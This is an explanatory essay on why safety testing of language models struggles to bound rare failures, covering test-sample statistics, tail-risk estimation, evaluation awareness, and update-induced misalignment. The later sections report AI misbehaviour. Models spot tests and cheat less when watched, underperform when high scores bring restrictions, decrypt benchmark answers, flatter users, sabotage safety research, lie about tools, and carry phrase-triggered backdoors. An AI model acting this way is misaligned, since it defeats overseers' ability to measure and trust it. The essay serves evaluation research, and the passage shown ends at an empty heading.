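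Suppose a chatbot gets through 10,000 test conversations without a failure. Testers can then be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If people hold a billion conversations a day with it, the test result is compatible with as many as 300,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, testers would need 3 billion conversations without a failure, which is three days' worth of use. In general, to be 95% confident of less than one expected failure in a given number of uses, testers need about three times that many tests without a failure.

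Published safety tests are much smaller. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would pass test sets of various sizes without any failures. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest set in the comparison has 2,100.

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
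|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur offers this partly as a defence of such tests. Small test sets work well for common failures, since finding no failures on 299 prompts rules out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. But for a failure that happens once in 100,000 cases, a clean result on 520 prompts is almost useless, because nearly every model with that failure rate would get one.

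Even these figures are too optimistic for most test sets, because the prompts are not independent. Their writers often produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one variation will probably handle the next. Kaur's correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* measures how closely results for the same template agree. With 25 prompts per template and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 150 independent ones, and the ceiling would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

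Failures can also cluster on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on school mathematics problems made from templates with changeable numbers, and found that the models failed at disproportionately high rates on a small set of inputs. A random sample still measures the average failure rate correctly, but a user whose work involves one of those inputs will meet the failure repeatedly, much as Waymo's cars kept mishandling closed freeways.

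Testers can also search for failures with red teams, which are people or programs that try to make a system misbehave. Kaur shows that such a search can provide as much evidence as thousands of random prompts if it separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a red team's campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign would then be nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. With a fixed set of prompts, testers would need about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. The difficulty is that, to find out the two percentages, testers would have to run the same campaign on models they already know to be unsafe or acceptable, and Kaur reports that laboratories almost never publish such a comparison.

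### Why nobody can test flight software for long enough

Aircraft engineers did this calculation decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a computer would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed, so a tester with one copy should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the wait falls to a million hours, or about 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

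A single failure is also weak evidence of the failure rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 10 billion hours would take about 30 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340 years with the same 10,000 copies.

Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the trend of improvement saves less time than engineers might hope, because the most common faults tend to appear first and each remaining fault takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for one experimental program and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

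Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how long a run without failures is likely to continue. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If the system has already run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the observer should give it this probability of surviving a further time *t*:

*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

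When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a failure-free period gives about even odds of another period as long. The odds are better only for shorter periods. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 95% chance of running for another 53 hours without one.

The same reasoning applies approximately to conversations. After 10,000 without a failure, there is about an even chance that the next 10,000 will also have none. At a billion conversations a day, users have 10,000 in less than a second.

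An observer who has good reason to expect reliability can claim more than this. But in Littlewood and Strigini's example, where the target is a million hours and the test lasts only 1,000, the observer must practically believe that the system will meet the target before the test begins. A developer's good record adds only a little. After *n* successes in *n* similar projects, the chance that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) by their formula. Ten successes out of ten would leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target.

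### Are language models the exception?

Butler and Finelli also gave a general formula for test time, and it has an interesting exception. Let *R* be the time needed to test one input, *K* the number of inputs the system receives per hour in use, *t* the length of the mission in hours, and *P* the acceptable probability of failure during the mission. The expected time until a test reveals a failure is

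*D* ≈ *RKt* / *P*.

If each test takes a tenth of a second and the target is still one in a billion, a flight computer that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. A system that receives one input an hour needs about 32 years, and one that receives an input a month needs only 16 days. So people can test a rarely used system to this standard if each test is quick. Butler and Finelli did not expect this to help much in practice, because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one.

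Language models seem to fit the exception surprisingly well. Copies of a model are identical, and a large developer can run very many at once. If each request counts as a mission with a single input, *Kt* is 1, and with *m* copies the formula becomes

*D* ≈ *R* / (*mP*).

If each test takes a minute and the developer runs a million copies at once, the expected wait for a one-in-a-billion failure is 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. The 3 billion clean tests required by the rule of three would take 50 hours. If each test cost one cent, an invented figure, they would cost $30 million in total. A leading developer could afford that, so the objection that testing would take centuries does not apply to a chatbot.

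If each run takes eight hours instead of a minute, as it might for an agent, the 3 billion tests take about 2.7 years. By then the developer has probably replaced the model and has to start testing again. Even a failure rate of one in a billion would mean about one failure a day for a system used a billion times a day. To limit the expected number to one a year, the developer would need more than a trillion tests without a failure, at a cost of about $11 billion.

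Still, these are problems of money and computing, and both may ease. Somebody also has to decide whether each of those billions of tests passed, and the test cases have to be representative. These two requirements are much harder to meet by spending more.

### Who decides whether a test passed?

In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever decides whether the behaviour in a test was right or wrong. Butler and Finelli briefly mentioned the need for one as a reason why testing an input often takes longer than running it. For open-ended systems, this need is the main obstacle to testing. Checking 3 billion transcripts by hand at one minute each would take 50 million hours, or a year's work for about 25,000 people. Many agent tasks would take longer than a minute to check, because the reviewer would have to find out whether the agent had damaged something that its report does not mention.

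A simple program can mark some work, such as mathematics with checkable answers. For most other requests, developers use a second language model as the grader, and its mistakes then become part of the result. Suppose the grader overlooks a share *s* of the failures, at random. The rule of three becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n*(1 − *s*)),

so a grader that misses half the failures merely doubles the ceiling, and the testers can compensate with twice as many tests. False alarms are manageable too. If the grader wrongly flags one good transcript in 10,000, people have 300,000 transcripts to check after 3 billion tests, which is tedious but possible.

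The problem is more serious when the grader overlooks a whole kind of failure. If it can't recognize that a certain combination of medicines is dangerous, for instance, the model could recommend that combination in every relevant conversation and still pass 3 billion tests. Running 3 billion more wouldn't reveal the failure. Medical reviewers are used to this problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of treatments, advises anyone who reads that no serious effects occurred to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

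The developer must also decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how many failures will occur in use by multiplying the failure probability by the number of queries, and repeats the calculation under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful answers, the next adds answers where the model should have refused but didn't, and the broadest adds gibberish. A broad definition can make testing easier, because more common events take fewer tests to measure. A developer could count near misses, as aviation does, and measure their rate quite accurately. But the developer would also need a separate argument about how often a near miss turns into a disaster.

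OpenAI has tried to obtain representative cases by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut each conversation off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Graders built on GPT-5 then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues write that this method largely turns the coverage problem into a sample-size problem and an auditing problem. The auditing problem is again the oracle problem of how to tell whether an output is acceptable.

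The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were useful. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across about 1.3 million conversations. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. They attribute this 21-fold error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product.

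OpenAI adds that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that limit would occur about 5,000 times a day. The same graders marked both the simulated and the real conversations, so a kind of failure they cannot recognise would be missing from both the forecast and the check on it.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

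An ordinary test records only whether the system failed, not how close it came to failing. A language model's output is partly random, so a query that gets a safe reply today may get a dangerous one tomorrow. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term elicitation probability for the chance that a particular query produces a particular behaviour. A single test will usually miss the behaviour whether that probability is one in 500 or one in 10 billion, but over a very large number of queries the behaviour will appear far more often in the first case.

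Jones and colleagues measure these probabilities for a small set of queries and use the highest ones to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. The forecast relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
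2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
3. Extend the line to a larger number of queries and convert the score back into a probability.

A straight line in these scores means that −ln *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of queries begins at a probability of one in a million and the top 0.1% at one in 10,000. Then −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 2/3.

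| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | about 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | about 1.7% |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But according to the forecast, 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces the behaviour about once in 60 attempts. The forecast is also sensitive to the measurements. If the second figure were one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast would fall from 1.7% to 0.6%.

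Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some of the other forecasts must have been far off, because the average error on a logarithmic scale was about fifty-fold. The method underestimated the true value, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments tracked the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate, but a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers also produced good forecasts.

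No single query needs to be especially dangerous for the total risk to be high. The probability of at least one failure among *n* queries is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

With a million queries at one in a million each, this comes to 63%.

The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may take it into new settings. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, for instance from 100 queries to 100,000. They expect the line to continue to billions, but nobody has checked, and it might not if some rare phrase reliably sets off a failure. If no test query resembles that phrase, the ten highest scores contain no sign of it, and a line that assumes the danger grows smoothly will miss it.

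One response is to change the model rather than the forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a model extra training so that extreme-value forecasts of its risk become more accurate. A regulator might well prefer a model with slightly higher but forecastable risk to one with lower average risk whose worst behaviour nobody can estimate.

### Measuring one-in-a-billion outputs

The forecasts depend on elicitation probabilities, and measuring small ones by repetition takes many attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

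Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of repetitions. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration. To do this, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it once in ten. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as one thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. In their experiments, the method typically required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

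They also found that these probabilities can change greatly with the wording of a request. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about five in a trillion. A harmless-looking paraphrase raised it to 1.5 in 1,000, roughly 300 million times as high. A tester could therefore know the exact risk for the first wording and still know almost nothing about the risk for the second.

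Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, took importance sampling much further by adjusting the model's weights. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in the group that was easiest to check, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as repeated sampling, even counting the work of adjusting the weights. They used two small models and a fixed prompt. They also needed events whose true probability they could establish independently, which is not yet possible for an event such as an agent quietly deleting the wrong database.

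Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) vary the prompt instead. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, they reach rare behaviour in stages. To take invented numbers as an example, they might keep the tenth of prompts that produce the longest answers, search near those for prompts that produce longer ones, and keep the top tenth again. After six rounds they would reach one-in-a-million behaviour, because a tenth to the sixth power is a millionth. The method needs no access to a model's weights, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. But the researchers generate the prompts artificially, and their estimates changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models under common conditions, not as rates to expect in use.

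*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimating the probability of a rare output can hide a real danger, while overestimating it wastes auditors' time. Even so, these techniques have made progress on the problem that Butler and Finelli could not solve. Researchers can now estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion output without a billion runs, as long as somebody has specified the prompt or mix of prompts and described the failure well enough for a grader to recognise it.

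### Estimating how much the tests have missed

When nobody can list the situations a system will face, testers can at least estimate how often an unfamiliar one will arrive. They sort the cases they have seen into kinds and count the kinds that occurred exactly once. If *f*₁ is that count and *n* is the number of cases, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next case belongs to a new kind is

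*U* ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

Of the *n* cases in the collection, *f*₁ belong to a kind that occurred only once. Only these would have been new to someone who had seen all the other cases, so the next case should be new with a probability of about *f*₁/*n*.

Suppose testers sort 10,000 conversations by the task the user wanted done, and 200 tasks appear only once. The estimated share of all conversations that involve tasks missing from the tests is 200/10,000, or 2%. At a billion conversations a day, that would be about 20 million a day.

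Ecologists use estimates like this to judge how many species they have not yet found. *STADS* (2018) brought the idea to software testing, where a tool may feed a program millions of generated inputs and record which parts of the code each one runs. Every new path through the code counts as a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no test has exposed an error, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test will expose one, since the error would be a new discovery. Testers can also use the estimate to decide when to stop, because a very low figure means more tests of the same sort will find little.

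With an ordinary program, the tool can define the kinds exactly. With a language model, someone has to choose them, and the estimate depends largely on that choice. If the testers sort conversations into 30 broad subjects, every subject will probably appear many times, and the estimate will be zero. If they treat every different wording as its own kind, nearly every conversation will be unique, and the estimate will be close to 100%. A useful sorting would group cases that the model handles in the same way, but it is hard to know which cases those are, as the paraphrases that Angell and colleagues tested show. A language model can also fail on a kind of task that the testers have already seen, and the estimate does not cover those errors.

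Counting kinds gives an estimate of *U*, which is how often unfamiliar cases arise, but not of how much harm they do. The expected harm from unfamiliar cases is *U* multiplied by the average harm that such a case does. The 2% might all be requests for birthday poems in unusual metres, or it might include an engineer's request for an agent to reorganise the controls of a water plant. The rule of three does cover unfamiliar cases if the tests are representative, but it limits only how often the system fails. After 10,000 clean tests, a failure rate of up to 0.03% remains possible. If one of those failures could poison a town, a tester needs to know what the failures would be as well as how many to expect.

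## Why do test results carry over poorly to real use?

The previous section's calculations assumed that test cases come from the same mix as real use, but they rarely do. Testers choose cases that are easy to mark or hard to pass, and users and tools behave differently in real use than in tests. The model may also recognise a test and act differently. The developer may update the model after testing and change its behaviour in areas that nobody retests.

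### The evaluation gap

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be in practice, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". They trace it partly to benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, many of which don't measure the ability they are supposed to. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model can often find the right answer by a shortcut. Developers may also have trained the model on the test questions, and most don't track or disclose this. Even a sound benchmark may not predict what happens with real users, whose requests vary too much for testers to foresee every kind of failure.

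The evidence comes from studies that compared test scores with real-world results. In one, an agent wrote working code, but the code still needed a lot of human work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another, experienced programmers believed that AI sped them up on complex tasks, but it slowed them down by 19%.

All of this evidence predates December 2025, and much of it concerns usefulness rather than danger. Models have improved greatly since then, but the gap between their test results and their usefulness in real work has not closed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The tasks come from one organisation, and a model that falls short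 as an employee may still be safe. Studies of each cause separately give better evidence about safety.

### Cases chosen for convenience or difficulty

Suppose we sort everything people ask of a model into kinds. Let π(*k*) be the share of real requests that belong to kind *k*, and *f*(*k*) the model's failure rate on that kind. Its failure rate in use is

Σ π(*k*) *f*(*k*).

A test with different shares, τ(*k*), measures Σ τ(*k*) *f*(*k*) instead. The model that does better on the test can even be the one that fails more often in real use. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a trick question and the rest are ordinary. Model A fails on 20% of trick questions and 0.01% of ordinary ones, while model B fails on 10% and 0.05%. On a test made up entirely of trick questions, B would fail half as often as A. In real use, B would fail about 51 times per 100,000 requests and A about 12 times.

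GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers about violent crime more often than GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests, but less often in real conversations. The tests used "challenging prompts", which are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. The share of unsafe answers to the prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% with GPT-5 to 4.1% with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that in real conversations the rate of such answers fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

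The prompts about extremism had the opposite fault. They produced no unsafe answers from any of the four models tested, so they could not show a change. In real use, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4, though the size of the increase is uncertain because the first figure represents only a couple of cases. Difficult prompts can still show how badly a model can behave under pressure, but they are a poor guide to how often it will do so in real use.

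### Different users and different tools

Test writers usually state a task completely, in one message, without irrelevant details. Users leave things out, add things that don't matter and react to what the model tells them. Bengio and colleagues report that irrelevant information in a mathematics problem can significantly reduce a model's accuracy, and that a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's whole task. They also cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous replies.

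OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations with an unreleased model predicts misbehaviour less accurately when the conversations are older and come from other users. Williams and colleagues found that its forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the method still identified the better of two models 64% of the time, so older conversations from other users are still useful.

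Users also change while a model is in service. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI changing the model's instructions, so it is hard to say how much the users contributed. An accurate test result may still be wrong two months later, even if the model's weights have not changed.

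### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by showing a model a record of a conversation and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models this way on 746 records. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

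These scores depend on details of the method. Every model judged records of conversations with Claude models to be more like real use than other records, so changing the mix of records could change the ranking. The best wording for the question also varied by model, and Li and colleagues chose it separately for each one. However, they did not correct these scores for the mix of records, and they had to assume that the models answered honestly.

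Models can almost perfectly recognize the tests that developers commonly use. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition in three ways for GPT-5.2. They asked the model to classify each record, looked for statements in its written reasoning that it was undergoing a safety test, and looked for any reasoning about graders or oversight, which they call metagaming.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Metagaming |
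|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing unwanted goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (a public set of software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or wanting help with school assignments.

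The first two columns differ so much because the first measures whether a model can identify a test when asked, while the second measures whether it mentions the test in its written reasoning. A model may never consider the question unless asked, so the first column is closer to an upper limit on how often models recognise tests on their own. The second gives a lower limit, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

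Developers can also look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six openly available models it studied represented tests and real use differently in at least some layers. Anthropic uses internal evidence of this kind in its safety audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the latest figures. For Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, graders linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly older models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

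### Does recognition change behaviour?

Recognition distorts a test only if the model behaves differently because of it. Suppose a model treats a share *a* of cases as tests. If it misbehaves at a rate *f*ₜ in those cases and *f*ᵣ in the cases it takes to be real, its overall rate is

*a f*ₜ + (1 − *a*) *f*ᵣ.

When asked, GPT-5.2 identifies about 99% of tests as tests and mistakes about 5% of real use for tests. If a model with these rates misbehaved in 1% of the cases it took for tests and 10% of those it took for real use (invented figures), testers would measure a misbehavior rate of 1.09%, while users would experience 9.55%. If the model behaved the same in both kinds of case, its ability to recognize tests would not distort the results. A safety assessment therefore needs to estimate the difference in behavior, and cheema complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2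 gives little or no estimate of its size or direction.

One small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

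This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The model may already have suspected a test, so the 34% may understate how often it would cheat if it were sure the task was real. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across a larger set of tasks built as traps. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weakness in its scoring, and peralice found that it lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5. If that holds up, its good record on the traps is partly due to its skill at spotting them.

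In more controlled experiments, researchers strengthen or suppress the internal activity associated with a model's awareness of being tested, without changing the prompt. Li and colleagues cite three such studies, including work by Anthropic on its own models, in which this changed safety-related behaviour. Awareness can therefore affect behaviour, at least under artificial manipulation, but how much it does so in a developer's ordinary tests remains poorly measured.

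Li and colleagues note that a model might also behave worse in a test than in real use, because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In September 2026, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its 5.1 models rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low".

Tests can also understate or overstate a model's ability. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. Conversely, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web research benchmark and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way is evidence of some ability, but not of the ability to find obscure facts.

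*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Updates that spread

Developers change their models after testing them, often to adjust something that seems harmless, such as tone. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so repeating the benchmarks after the update would not have revealed the increase in errors.

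An update can have such effects because a network uses many of the same weights for everything it does. Write *F*(*x*; *w*) for some measure of the model's response to an input *x* when its weights are *w*. After a small change Δ to the weights,

*F*(*x*; *w* + Δ) ≈ *F*(*x*; *w*) + ∇*F*(*x*; *w*) · Δ,

where ∇*F* records how sensitive the response is to each weight. The training examples determine Δ, but the last term applies to every possible input. For an unrelated input it is often close to zero, but nothing in ordinary training ensures this.

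In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that had passed its tests but was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its release. The company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

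The update had passed its automated tests, and a small trial with real users had gone well. Some expert testers who talked to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable numbers. Although the trial's cases came from real use, it was a poor test for sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery.

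Training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can also make it behave badly on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

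When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same flawed code did not have this effect. The model apparently learned something about the intention behind the answers as well as how to write bad code. It still refused most openly harmful requests, so a standard refusal test could have missed the change.

Later work found the same effect in other models and with training data other than computer code. Edward Turner and colleagues produced it by training models with as few as half a billion weights on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Researchers at OpenAI found internal features linked to the misaligned answers and called the strongest one a "toxic persona". They also found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the damage, which is encouraging, although developers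 would first have to know about the damage.

These experiments used deliberately bad training data, which a careful developer would try to exclude. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested a setup closer to normal practice. They taught a model about ways of cheating, then trained it on coding exercises that Anthropic had used in real training. Once the model learned to cheat on the exercises, it also began to sabotage safety research in some tests. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat tests, but it remained misaligned when working as an agent.

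An engineer who changes one module of conventional software can trace which other parts depend on it and retest those, but developers of a language model cannot trace what a change will affect. Retesting only the programming ability of Betley's model would have revealed the security flaws but missed the changes in its other behavior. MacDiarmid's chat tests would have misled developers about how the model behaved as an agent. The cautious course is to treat every update as a new model and repeat all the tests.

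Even repeating every test can miss a change in behavior. Betley and colleagues trained another version of the model to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain phrase. It then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when they contained that phrase, so the tests could find nothing unless one of them happened to include it.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is meant to address several of these problems. As the previous section described, a new model writes the next reply in real conversations between users and its predecessor. The cases therefore reflect actual use and rarely look like tests, and OpenAI can repeat the exercise after an update. OpenAI searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and forecasts the rates of known kinds, then repeats these measurements after release.

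Williams and colleagues studied 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models. Eleven of their 20 categories concern disallowed or sensitive content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The others include inventing facts and lying about tools. The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after release but before looking at the results.

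When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Part of that gap comes from the extremism prompts, which never produced an unsafe answer and so counted as wrong three times. The simulation still leads, but by less, when extremism is excluded (9 of 10 cases against 7) or when all 27 comparisons, including small changes, are counted (20 against 16).

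Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than a simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not overall. The following rates, per 100,000 replies, show both good and bad forecasts.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's measured rate |
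|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Many rates hardly changed between the two models, so the old rate was a good forecast for them. The simulation was most useful where the rate changed substantially, and came closer than the old rate in 8 of 11 such categories. But a developer can't know before release which rates will change substantially. A developer who relied on the old rate would have missed a threefold increase in lying about tools, while the simulation wrongly predicted a large improvement in inventing facts, a problem that got worse.

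The forecast in the previous section that was wrong by a factor of 21 was for calculator hacking, which means passing off arithmetic in the browser as a search. Williams and colleagues tested how much of the error came from the artificial setting and how much from differences in users' messages. They first replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that any difference from its measured rates had to come from the artificial setting. They then compared replays of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's conversations to isolate the effect of the different messages. The artificial setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real setting, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5.

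Williams and colleagues mainly suspect that the mismatch for calculator hacking arose because they had generated the replies with different software from the real product, which they have since corrected. The simulated tools may also have contributed, since calculator hacking involves a browser. Tools are the harder problem because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as the current state of a website or a folder of files. Nobody can reconstruct all of that, and giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

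To make tests more like real use, OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They asked GPT-5.4 to tell real continuations from simulated ones, and at first it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. This is impressive, but a more capable model than GPT-5.4 might still be able to tell the two apart.

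### What a replay cannot contain

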